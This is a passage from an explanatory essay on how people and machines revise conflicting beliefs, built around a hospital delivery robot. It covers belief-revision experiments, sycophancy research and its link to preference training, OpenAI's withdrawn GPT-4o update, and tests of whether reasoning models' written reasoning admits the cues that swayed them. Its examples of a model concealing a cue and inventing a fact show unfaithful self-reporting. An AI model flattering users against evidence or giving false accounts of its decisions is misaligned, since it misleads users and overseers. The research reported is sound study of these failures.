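The second step makes the choice depend on how people picture the claims, not on a fixed ranking. Hasson and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Why Believability Cannot Explain Belief Revision*, tested for one with 32 Princeton students. The students read pairs of statements, half of them with the same form as the robot's first two beliefs. For example, one speaker claimed that the helium would be liquid if the experiment had followed the proper procedure, and another claimed that the experiment had done so. When the students judged which statement was more believable, 19 leaned towards the plain statement and 4 towards the conditional one. In other trials, they also learned for a fact that the helium wasn't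 liquid, and 17 leaned towards the conditional and 9 towards the plain statement.

A ranking measured before the conflict would therefore have predicted the wrong result for many of these students. A simple probabilistic model has the same problem, because if the robot treats the rule and the nurse's claim as independent, whichever was more probable before the contradiction remains more probable after it.

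Other studies suggest that people don't always defend the rule. In earlier experiments by Elio and Pelletier, people tended to give it up, perhaps because they knew that there was a conflict and didn't have to work it out. Oaksford and Chater also cite 2012 research by Wolf and colleagues, in which people lowered their belief in a rule when they faced counterexamples to it. The order of the statements also mattered in the helium experiment. In problems like the robot's, students who started with the conflicting facts favoured the conditional if they had read it first, but slightly favoured the plain statement if they had read that first. A designer has no reason to copy this order effect, because the order in which the robot stored the rule and the nurse's remark has no bearing on whether the lift works.

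### Explanations in place of small changes

In research from 2011, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird gave people three statements that can't all be true: anyone bitten by a viper dies, someone was bitten by a viper, and that person didn't die. The smallest repair would be to say that viper bites aren't always deadly, or that the viper didn't bite this person. But people more often suggested that the victim had received an antidote or was wearing heavy clothing. They still chose these explanations when they could compare all four answers.

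The antidote contradicts the rule about vipers, but it also adds a new detail to the story that the listener can check. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) cites earlier findings that explanations guide later action better than adjustments to beliefs alone, and notes that people's revisions often differ from those of the classical theory. Four experiments in *Changing your mind* (Walsh and Johnson-Laird, 2009) also support the view that people resolve inconsistencies by explaining how the inconsistencies arose. *Cognitive changes from explanations* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2013) found in two further experiments that people changed their claims faster when they already had an explanation in mind.

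Explaining exceptions to a rule helps the robot decide what to do. On 4 of its 24 mornings without a lift, the lift worked but didn't come. Suppose that on 3 of those mornings someone was holding the doors on another floor, and on the other the call hadn't registered. Knowing this, the robot can look at the floor display and press the button again. If the lift then arrives, the robot avoids a trip up the ramp and has no reason to think worse of the nurse. Noting only that "the rule has exceptions" would cover all 4 mornings but wouldn't give the robot anything to try.

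An explanation can also show that the rule was never as strict as it looked. If the rule that working lifts come within a minute were strict, it would hold even when someone is holding the doors, which nobody believes. Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, observe that general statements such as "cars cause accidents" allow exceptions, whereas "all snow storms cause schools to close" does not. If the robot's rule allows exceptions, a late lift is surprising but doesn't contradict it. The robot may then keep the rule for planning and add held doors as an exception, though it should lower its confidence in the rule if exceptions become common.

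### Giving up more than necessary

People add beliefs that logic doesn't call for, and Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's research on domino effects found that they also reject beliefs they could have kept. In the first experiment, 32 people read short stories, such as one in which David put a book on the shelf, the shelf collapsed, and the vase broke. The researchers then contradicted one of the events, for example by adding that David had not put a book on the shelf, and asked whether one of the three events had happened. The shelf could have collapsed for another reason, so minimal change requires people to keep believing that it did.

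They mostly stopped believing it. The table gives the share of answers that accepted an event nobody had contradicted. In the unrelated stories, nothing suggested that one event had caused another. In one, a closet creaked, a tap dripped and some lawn sprinklers started.

| Event the researchers contradicted | Causal stories | Unrelated stories |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 89% |
| Second | 55% | 79% |
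| Third | 83% | 89% |

A second experiment, with 20 people, asked only about events that nobody had contradicted. The shares for the causal stories were 18%, 50% and 80%. In a third, 24 people rated how likely the remaining events were on a scale from −3 to 3, and the averages for the causal stories were −1.31, −0.79 and 0.19. The samples were small and the stories very short, but the pattern was the same each time. The unrelated stories make it unlikely that people had simply stopped trusting a narrator who had made a mistake.

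Whether people were wrong to reject the later events depends on how the narrator knew about them. If the narrator saw the broken vase, then it is broken no matter who put what on the shelf. If the narrator only heard that David had put a book on a weak shelf and guessed the rest, there is no longer a reason to believe that the shelf collapsed or the vase broke.

The robot could easily face the same problem. Suppose the nurse tells it that an engineer came and reset the lift, which now works. The robot then learns from the entrance records that no engineer came. If the nurse has just ridden up in the lift, the robot should still believe that the lift works. If she only assumed so because she thought an engineer had come, the robot should drop that belief. A robot that always made the smallest change would keep the belief in both cases, while one that copied the people in these experiments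 would probably drop it in both.

To get both cases right, the robot needs a record of what each belief is based on. Programs called truth maintenance systems keep such records by linking each belief to its justifications, and they remove a belief when it loses its last justification. Such a program would also have removed the robot's belief that calling the lift was a waste of time as soon as the robot stopped believing the log.

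Such links make the two sides of the dispute easier to reconcile. The robot should look for explanations, because it can use them to decide what to test and to identify which beliefs are in doubt. It should then leave unchanged every belief whose support the explanation doesn't affect. Minimal change should limit how far a repair spreads, but it is a poor way to choose the repair.

### Explaining a contradiction away

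Searching for explanations also carries a risk. *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of research by Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and others, reports that people who have an explanation available, true or not, are less likely to notice that statements are inconsistent. This often does no harm, because everyday rules have exceptions and listeners have to allow for them. But a robot that settled on "someone is holding the doors" could wait at a broken lift for an hour without registering that anything was wrong. It should therefore store the conflict along with its explanation, and set a deadline for checking whether the explanation holds. If someone is holding the doors, the lift should come soon after they let go.

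An explanation can remove a contradiction and still be a poor one. Kampik and Gabbay give the example of the football coach José Mourinho, who took over at Tottenham in 2019. A journalist reminded him that, while coaching Chelsea, he had said he would never go to Tottenham because he loved Chelsea's fans too much. Mourinho replied that this was before Chelsea sacked him. His answer made the two positions consistent, but he and the journalists laughed, since he had plainly implied that his loyalty would outlast the job.

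People also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. In *Motivated explanation*, Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey (2015) distinguish the aim of finding the correct explanation from aims such as justifying oneself or shifting blame. They argue that these aims can affect every stage of explanation, from searching memory to weighing evidence, and note that people think more carefully when they expect others to judge the result. A robot has no self-esteem to protect, but if its designers reward it for deliveries that look blameless, it could learn to favour explanations in which the nurse was wrong over those in which it pressed the button badly.

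### How much consistency a system needs

The robot has had only three beliefs to reconcile so far, but it may store thousands, and checking them all for contradictions can be as hard as giving every combination a probability. With a hundred yes-or-no facts, a program that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Better programs are far faster on many real problems, but nobody knows a method that is fast on all of them.

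People aren't fully consistent either. *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto) reports that people find it easy to check whether statements are consistent when the first possibility they think of also fits the later statements. *Illusions in reasoning about consistency* (Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and colleagues) found that the task gets harder as the number of possibilities grows, and that people make predictable mistakes because they picture what is true according to a statement and neglect what is false. *Do Whales Have Hair?* (Sommer and Lombrozo) reports two experiments, with 500 and 274 people, which found that individuals hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. For example, someone might believe that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair, but deny that whales have hair.

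Oaksford and Chater suggest that people can cope with this because they don't have to repair their beliefs alone. Each person has only fragments of knowledge, and others fill the gaps or object when something is wrong. In their example, some hunter-gatherers return to their group and say where to find food, and another member objects, having already looked there and found nothing. The group has to settle that disagreement, but nobody has to check all of anyone's beliefs. On this view, consistency is mainly local. People test it when someone challenges a claim, and use the rest of their knowledge as background.

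This is a plausible account of how people manage, and it fits what Sommer and Lombrozo found. It's less reassuring as a plan for a robot, because only people who know what the robot believes and are in a position to object can challenge it. If the robot has stored two different beds for the same patient, people may not notice until it has taken the medicine to the wrong one, and at night there may be no one in the corridor for it to ask.

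The robot should therefore also check its beliefs before it acts on them. For a trip by lift, it would gather the beliefs that the plan depends on, such as where the patient is, whether the lift works and how long the lift takes, and test them all together. Testing them in pairs could miss a contradiction, as the three beliefs about the lift show. A contradiction about the hospital's car park could wait, but the robot would have to reason only from the beliefs it had gathered. If it applied classical logic to everything it had stored, it could derive any conclusion from the car park contradiction, including that the ward is on fire.

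A local repair can also cause problems elsewhere. If the robot stops believing that the lift works for this delivery but has planned three more deliveries by lift that afternoon, those plans need revising. If each belief were linked to the plans that depend on it, the robot could find those plans without searching everything. How much consistency the robot needs depends on what it is about to do, and a mistake about a patient's bed justifies a much wider check than a mistake about a lift.

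### Contradictions in a language model's notes

An agent built on a language model faces these problems in a different form. Its instructions, its notes from earlier steps and the pages it has just read may disagree, and all of them may be in the text from which the model predicts its next words. Unless a designer adds them, the agent has no explicit ranking of which beliefs to give up and no step that removes the rejected ones. A note that the lift works may stay in the agent's file after the agent has concluded that it doesn't, and mislead the agent the next day.

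An agent can also reach the right judgement and fail to act on it. The agents that Robinson and colleagues tested often followed advice they had rated as harmful. Asking an agent whether two statements conflict is therefore a poor test of whether it revises its beliefs. A better test would check how the agent acts afterwards and whether it has dropped the conclusions it drew from the discarded belief.

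The story of the shelf could serve as such a test. In one version the narrator has seen the broken vase, and in another the narrator only assumes that it broke. The agent then learns that David never put a book on the shelf, and must decide whether to order a new vase. It should order one in the first version, but look at the shelf before ordering in the second. Scoring its answers only for consistency would not distinguish these cases, because believing that the vase is broken is consistent with the evidence in both.

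## Settling a disagreement with the person in the conversation

The next afternoon, a doctor asks the hospital robot to carry a blood sample downstairs in the lift. The robot answers that the lift is out of order, and she says it isn't. The robot could resolve a conflict between its own beliefs by giving one up, but this time one of the beliefs is the doctor's, so it has to find out why she holds it.

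### When two reasoners can't agree to disagree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people can't agree to disagree under certain conditions. Both must start with the same probabilities, called a shared prior, and use Bayes' rule to update them on whatever each then learns. If the probabilities they end up giving to a claim, called their posteriors, are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two posteriors, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

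To see why, let C be the set of situations that their common knowledge leaves open. The different things the doctor might have observed divide C into parts. Her posterior must be the same in every part, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of the claim given C is an average over those parts, so it equals her posterior. By the same reasoning it equals the robot's. Since they share a prior, there is only one such probability:

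doctor's posterior = P(claim | C) = robot's posterior

Two reasoners can reach agreement without ever mentioning their evidence. Suppose the robot and the doctor are on different floors, talking over an intercom, and both know that these four situations are equally likely:

| Situation | Lift works? | Display on the robot's floor | "Repaired" notice on the doctor's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Lit | Absent |
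| 2 | No | Lit | Absent |
| 3 | No | Dark | Absent |
| 4 | Yes | Dark | Present |

The display is lit and there is no notice. The robot can't tell situation 1 from situation 2, so it says 50%. The doctor learns nothing from this, because the robot would have said the same if the display were dark. She has seen no notice, so she says 33%. The robot can now work out that there is no notice, but it still says 50%. The doctor then learns that the display is lit, because a robot that knew there was no notice and saw a dark display would have said 0%. She moves to 50% as well. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges always end in agreement if the number of possible situations is finite.

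Sharing evidence is usually better than sharing only probabilities. Suppose the lift works only when two switches are in the same position, every combination is equally likely, and the robot and the doctor each see a different switch. Both say there is a 50% chance that the lift works, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether it works.

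A real robot and doctor don't meet Aumann's conditions. They don't share a prior, because the robot's starting probabilities come from its designers and its records, while the doctor's come from years of working in the building. Their posteriors aren't common knowledge either, because she says "it works" rather than "I'm 90% sure", and she can't see the robot's figure. Neither can count on the other to apply Bayes' rule correctly. Later theorems show that people with nearly the same prior must end up nearly agreeing, but the robot can't easily find out how close its prior is to hers.

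The theorem is still useful for finding the cause of a disagreement. If the robot and the doctor keep disagreeing, they must have different evidence or different starting assumptions, or one of them has misunderstood the other or reasoned badly. They have to talk about their reasons to find out which.

### Keeping track of who has claimed what

In 1970, the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that a formal model of dialogue should give each speaker a commitment store, a list of the claims the speaker has made or accepted and not withdrawn. If one speaker asks "why?" about a claim on the other's list, the other must give a reason for it or withdraw it.

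Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, which also sorts conversations by their purpose. In a persuasion dialogue, each speaker tries to convince the other, starting from claims the other accepts. In an inquiry, the speakers try to establish the truth together. The robot and the doctor have made opposing claims, as people do at the start of a persuasion dialogue, but neither gains anything by winning, so they would do better to treat the conversation as an inquiry.

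Suppose the doctor and the robot ask each other for a reason. The doctor says she used the lift at two o'clock, and the robot cites a log entry from noon. Neither disputes the other's report, and both accept that a ride at two is better evidence about the afternoon than an entry from noon, so the robot withdraws its claim.

| Stage | Doctor's commitments | Robot's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claims | The lift works. | The lift is out of order. |
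| After giving reasons | The lift works. She used it at two. | The lift is out of order. The log listed it as out of order at noon. |
| After settling | The lift works. She used it at two. The log listed it as out of order at noon. | The same as the doctor's. |

The robot gave up its conclusion but still counted the log as evidence, since the log may well have been accurate at noon. The robot and the person had different evidence but judged it by the same standards.

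The robot and the doctor may disagree because they have different standards. Suppose the robot accepts that the doctor used the lift at two but still calls it out of order, because the hospital requires an engineer to sign off every repair. Hearing about more rides won't change its answer. They will have to discuss the rule, and may find that they mean different things by "out of order". The robot can test for a difference in standards by assuming the doctor's evidence is true and checking whether they still disagree.

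Because commitments are public, the robot can track them without guessing what anyone thinks. But people can commit to things they don't believe. A doctor in a hurry might say "fine, it's broken" about the lift, then use it to take the sample down herself. Two speakers can also commit to the same falsehood, and nothing in the model will show that it is false.

The doctor might also be persuaded too easily. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes cases in which people adopt a belief because of what an AI system told them, act on it and keep it. If the robot sounded so certain that the doctor began to doubt her memory of the ride, her agreement would add nothing to its log, and the robot would lose the better evidence she had.

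### Keeping the user's belief apart from the facts

Commitments show what people have said, but the robot sometimes needs to know what they believe. Suppose it brings a patient breakfast and she refuses it because she believes she is having a scan today and mustn't eat. The schedule lists the scan for tomorrow. If the robot stores "the scan is today" as a fact, it takes the breakfast away and she goes hungry needlessly. If it stores only "the scan is tomorrow", it can't explain her refusal or identify the belief it needs to correct.

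The robot therefore has to store her belief separately from its own. It also has to allow for its own belief being wrong, since a doctor may have moved the scan without updating the schedule. It can't compare its beliefs with the facts directly, but it can ask a nurse whether the schedule is correct.

Language models have become better at tracking what each character in a story believes. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models showed some grasp of characters' false beliefs but failed after small changes to the story. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses a harder test. One character has a false belief about a colour, another knows the truth, and the model must say what the second character thinks the first believes. Models trained only to predict text failed at every size tested. Models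 further trained to follow instructions passed at sizes of about 7 billion parameters and above, and the most advanced models made no errors.

Models have had more trouble with the beliefs of the person they are talking to. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models in *Belief in the Machine*, an early version of a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% when it was false. Models did better on questions about a third person's beliefs (80.7%) than on questions about the user's own (54.4%).

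Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study of 24 models using 13,000 questions. On average, models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief was someone else's, their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. They also told true statements from false ones about 91% of the time. So the models often failed to acknowledge a user's false belief, even though they could usually identify the facts and attribute false beliefs to other people.

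In the Stanford interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains. If he then asks what fraction he believes people use, it answers that the 10% figure is a myth. He concludes that such systems lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, argue for a less serious explanation, that the models mistakenly check whether a claim is true when the user has asked only about a belief. They gave 10 models with public weights the same kind of question and varied the verb. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, while with "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better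 on false claims. Models answered 25.1% of the questions about false claims correctly when their written reasoning checked the facts, and 75.8% when it didn't.

Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and similar verbs, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore mostly report the user's belief, though many didn't do so by default. Neither study shows how today's best assistants would do, because Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading companies' closed models and the published study is now too old.

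Forbidding the hospital robot from checking facts would be a poor solution, because the patient needs it to say both that she believes the scan is today and that the schedule lists it for tomorrow. The test allows only "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" as answers, so a model can't get credit for saying both.

### Agreeing with the user against the evidence

A system can also make the opposite mistake and agree with the patient that her scan is today. If it does so against its own evidence, it is being sycophantic.

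Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model adopts a user's wrong answer because it gives the user's claim too much weight as evidence, not because it seeks the user's approval. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a claim that a plausible wrong answer was right. The models often switched when the user made the claim, but switched far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. However, a user's unsupported claim moved them more than a neutral third party's did.

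The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The models deferred to the user about equally in both cases, which suggests that they weren't agreeing to please an audience. But in both cases the researchers told them that only correctness would affect their score, which may have reduced the influence a user's approval has in ordinary use.

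If sycophancy comes from giving claims too much weight, a model that gives them less weight may also miss good corrections. In another comparison, where the suggested answer was right half the time, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy similarly made models less likely to follow credible sources as well as users.

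Shapira and colleagues found a possible cause inside two small models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to the user, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The researchers also searched separately for weights that supported learning from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 they found were also in the first set.

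Tests that only count how often a model accepts a false claim reward stubbornness. Suppose users challenge 100 right answers with wrong alternatives and 100 wrong answers with right ones. A model that always gives in would correct 100 mistakes and make 100 new ones, while a model that never gives in would get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy but leave all 100 mistakes in place. A better test would also count how often a model accepts good corrections, and would judge each correction by the support the user offered, since even a guess can be right.

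### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this can increase agreement with users' mistakes. In an idealised version of the training,

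P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp( β × r(y) )

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and β is how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the old model.

Suppose that before this training a model agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80%. If agreeing earns 1 more unit of reward than correcting, the model will agree 40% of the time when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. If correcting earns 1 more unit instead, agreement falls to 3% when β is 2. So the same training can reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on what people reward.

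The researchers tested real reward models on prompts in which a user was wrong, scoring 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed had a higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the rest. Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake.

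One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 would bring agreement back to 20%, the level before training. But developers would need a reliable way to tell when the user is wrong and when the answer agrees with them, which is hard when a user only hints at a belief.

This account is compatible with the finding that models defer to users even when only a grader will see the answer. Training on approval could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight, and the model could keep doing this when nobody is there to approve.

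OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

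The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. None of the tests that decided on release measured sycophancy, and asking whether users like a model is a poor way to detect it, because users may like being agreed with. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the problem the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused.

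### Whether a better model of the user makes flattery easier

A system that has to represent what users believe may also learn what they would like to hear. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. Zou warns that a system that builds a picture of its user may rely on stereotypes and misjudge what the person needs.

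The usual reply is that the system's goal is at fault, not its knowledge of the user. In Oktar and colleagues' model of vigilance, a benevolent speaker and a selfish one can predict a listener's response equally well. If the robot knows that the patient believes her scan is today, it can use this to correct her or to please her. A program can also flatter people it knows nothing about by telling everyone they are right.

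The experiments with reward models support this reply. The researchers kept the model and what it knew about the user the same, and its answers still moved towards agreement or correction depending on which the reward favoured. But developers can't always tell what goal their training has produced, as OpenAI's update shows. Until they can, it is safer to limit what the system knows about its users, because a system with a bad goal can do more harm if it knows them well.

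Correcting people often requires different knowledge about them than flattering them does. To explain the breakfast, the robot needs to know what the patient believes about her scan, but not her politics or what she is proud of. Knowing that she hates being corrected might also help, because the robot could then choose gentler words, but it should still tell her that the scan is tomorrow.

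## Giving a true account of one's own decision

The doctor who asked why the medicine was late would probably accept the answer "I wanted to reach the ward quickly, and I thought the lift was working." But she can't tell from this whether the robot had any such goal or belief, or whether its designers had merely trained it to produce sentences that people accept. An account is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. Depending on how a machine works, an account in terms of beliefs and goals can be faithful, and for some machines even literally true.

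### Reading the answer off the plan

Since the 1980s, programmers have built agents that store beliefs, goals and plans separately and consult them before acting. Computer scientists call them BDI agents, for belief, desire and intention. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, shows how such an agent can derive its answer to "why did you do X?" from its plans.

Their method uses a goal tree, with a goal at the top and actions at the tips of the branches. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch below them, often in a fixed order. For others, any one branch will do, and each of these options has a condition that the agent must believe before choosing it. The agent also has preferences among the options, which correspond to the valuings in Malle's theory. The researchers' example is an academic looking for coffee, but the method would also suit the hospital robot.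 Suppose the robot has three options for getting medicine upstairs and prefers the fastest:

| Option | Condition | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | The lift works | 2 minutes |
| Hand the medicine to a porter | A porter is free | 4 minutes |
| Take the ramp | The ramp is clear | 6 minutes |

The robot believes that the lift works, that the ramp is clear and that no porter is free, so it goes to the lift and calls it. If someone asks why it called the lift, the program collects these reasons:

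- The condition of the option it chose: "I believed that the lift worked."
- The conditions that ruled out other options: "No porter was free."
- Its preference over the options that remained: "I preferred the lift to the ramp because the lift is faster."
- What the action was preparing for: "I had to call the lift in order to ride in it."
- The goal that the action served: "I wanted to take the lift to the ward."

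The program also lists the conditions the action required, such as the robot being at the lift doors. It skips any branch of the tree that the robot hadn't started before the action, because that branch can't have influenced the action.

When the lift doesn't come, the option fails and the robot looks for another. If the doctor asks why it took the ramp, it can answer, "The ramp was clear, no porter was free, and I had already tried the lift without success." If she asks why it took the stairs, which it didn't, the program returns a special symbol meaning that the question makes no sense.

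These answers are faithful because the robot cites the same stored belief that its program checked before choosing. If that belief had been different, the robot would have chosen differently. But the answers stay faithful only as long as the goal tree matches the program that runs the robot. If an engineer changed how the robot chooses its route and forgot to update the tree, the robot's explanations would still be fluent, but they would describe the old program.

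### What the record has to contain

An agent that explains itself in this way also needs a record of what it did. In 1994, the computer scientist Lewis Johnson described agents for simulated air combat that recorded their decisions and gave reasons for them on request. These agents mostly reacted to events using stored knowledge, whereas a robot that makes its own plans has more to record.

Langley and colleagues require four abilities, which go beyond the answers about the lift and the ramp. The robot should also be able to describe what it expected from each option, suggest what would have been better in hindsight and discuss what it would have done in other situations. For example, it might tell the doctor that it had expected the lift to take two minutes and that it should have given up after three.

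The robot has to store such expectations when it makes the plan. If it worked them out afterwards from its updated records, which now include a lift that never came, it would probably overstate how long it had expected to wait.

Langley and colleagues require a robot to explain itself in terms familiar to people, but not to store its information in those terms. A route planner that works entirely with numbers could meet this requirement if someone had specified which numbers represent a belief that the lift works, and if the translation were correct.

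Translation is harder when several programs share a decision. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why it didn't stop, and the car answers that another car was close behind and that it couldn't make any other manoeuvre. By questioning the second part of the answer, the investigator eventually learns that the image-processing program had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human, because packages hid much of the person's body. The planning program's account was faithful but incomplete, because the mistake lay in a belief it had received from another program.

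Winikoff proposes giving each program its own recorder and its own explainer, and having each explanation point to any other program it depends on. The hospital robot's planner could then report that it believed the lift worked, and refer the doctor to the program that had decided to believe the nurse. Recording everything could take a lot of storage, so designers would have to decide in advance what information might be needed to answer future questions.

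They would also have to protect the record. After an accident, a manufacturer might want the log to show that a nurse had given bad information. Winikoff leaves open how to verify that explanations are authentic and honest, but suggests encryption or a separate hardware recorder. These would protect only what the robot had written, so if a faulty program recorded the wrong belief, the error would remain.

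### What people like to hear

Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of how someone had chosen a coffee. People preferred explanations with a comparison between the options, such as that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In another survey, about a software assistant, explanations that included preferences again did best. The surveys are useful for choosing among true explanations, but they don't show whether people can recognise a false one, because the participants couldn't inspect the program that made the decision.

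*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* describes a larger experiment with 14 short animations of traffic. First, 54 people each watched seven of the animations and explained what a blue car did. The researchers told half of them that the car was self-driving and just called it a car for the rest. They asked everyone for several kinds of explanation, including why the car had acted as it did to reach its goal, how the situation had influenced it, and what would have to change for it to act differently.

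Another 382 people rated the explanations. Answers to the questions about goals and about influences scored about equally well, and better than answers about what would have to change. Whichever question the writer was answering, the best predictor of a high rating was how much the explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. One explanation, that the car had acted "to obey traffic laws" and keep pedestrians safe, scored 4.8 out of 5. Another, that the car "just followed the directions", scored about 2.

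Whether the writers thought a person or a machine was driving made no detectable difference. But the researchers varied this only for the 54 writers. In the questions for the 382 raters, the researchers always described the car as self-driving, so the experiment doesn't show whether the raters would have judged explanations of a human driver the same way.

It also does not show that the popular explanations were true. The researchers had designed the animations, so no driving program had made a decision for the explanations to describe. Longer explanations also scored better, and a car trained on such ratings might give long explanations that cite a purpose, regardless of why it braked.

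### How well people know their own reasons

People's accounts of themselves have the same weakness. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what influenced them, and work out a plausible answer instead. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None of the shoppers gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't.

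In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring a certain answer to mind. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were later more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answer from 10% to 20%. But students tended to explain their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

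Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess what would influence the participants in some of their experiments. The outsiders' guesses resembled the participants' own accounts, whether or not those accounts were correct. This suggests that participants were applying common ideas about why people do things, not reporting something only they could observe.

Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may not have directly caused the shoppers' choices. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair they had looked at, position would matter only because it set the order. They could then have been right to deny that they chose a pair for its position. The objection weakens the stockings study, but it doesn't explain how people can give reasons for choices they never made.

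Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people sometimes give reasons for choices they didn't make. They gave 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting people who only said afterwards that they had noticed something. Some justified the choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In a later experiment, 180 shoppers tasted jams and teas and detected no more than a third of the swaps.

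The researchers called this choice blindness. People's explanations for swapped and genuine choices were similarly specific, emotional and certain, so a listener couldn't have told them apart by how convincing they sounded. This doesn't show that people invent the reasons for all their choices. The hospital robot has an advantage over people because its program would reject a question about stairs it never took.

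### Testing an account by removing a factor

When nobody can look up the reason for a decision, they can test an account of it by changing the situation. Let x be everything a system had to go on, C one part of it, and M(x) the decision. Then C made a difference if

M(x) ≠ M(x without C)

An account passes the test for a factor C if it lists C as an influence when C made a difference, and leaves it out when C made none. Testers need to count both missed influences and false reports of influence. Suppose they add a hint to 200 questions, and it changes a model's answer to 40 of them. A model that always reported following the hint would be right about those 40 answers but wrong about the other 160.

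The test can miss a factor when another would have had the same effect. If two nurses had told the robot that the lift worked, removing one report might not have changed its decision to call the lift, even though the two reports together explain that decision. Testers would have to remove both. They also have to check how often the system changes its decision for no particular reason. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that this happened in about 1–5% of cases with the language models they tested.

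### What language models leave out

Chua and Evans studied reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They asked each model a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the cue made the model switch to B, a second model judged whether the written reasoning admitted that the cue had influenced the answer, which required more than repeating the professor's opinion.

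One question was which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. A model that had correctly answered "Mississippian" switched to "Hohokam" when the professor favoured it. A faithful response noted that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that the professor had chosen Hohokam. An unfaithful one left out the professor and supported the answer with a made-up fact, that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders.

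The table shows the share of switched answers for which the model admitted the cue's influence. For the black-square cue, the researchers put a black square beside the right answer in each of several easy examples, then beside a possibly wrong answer to the real question.

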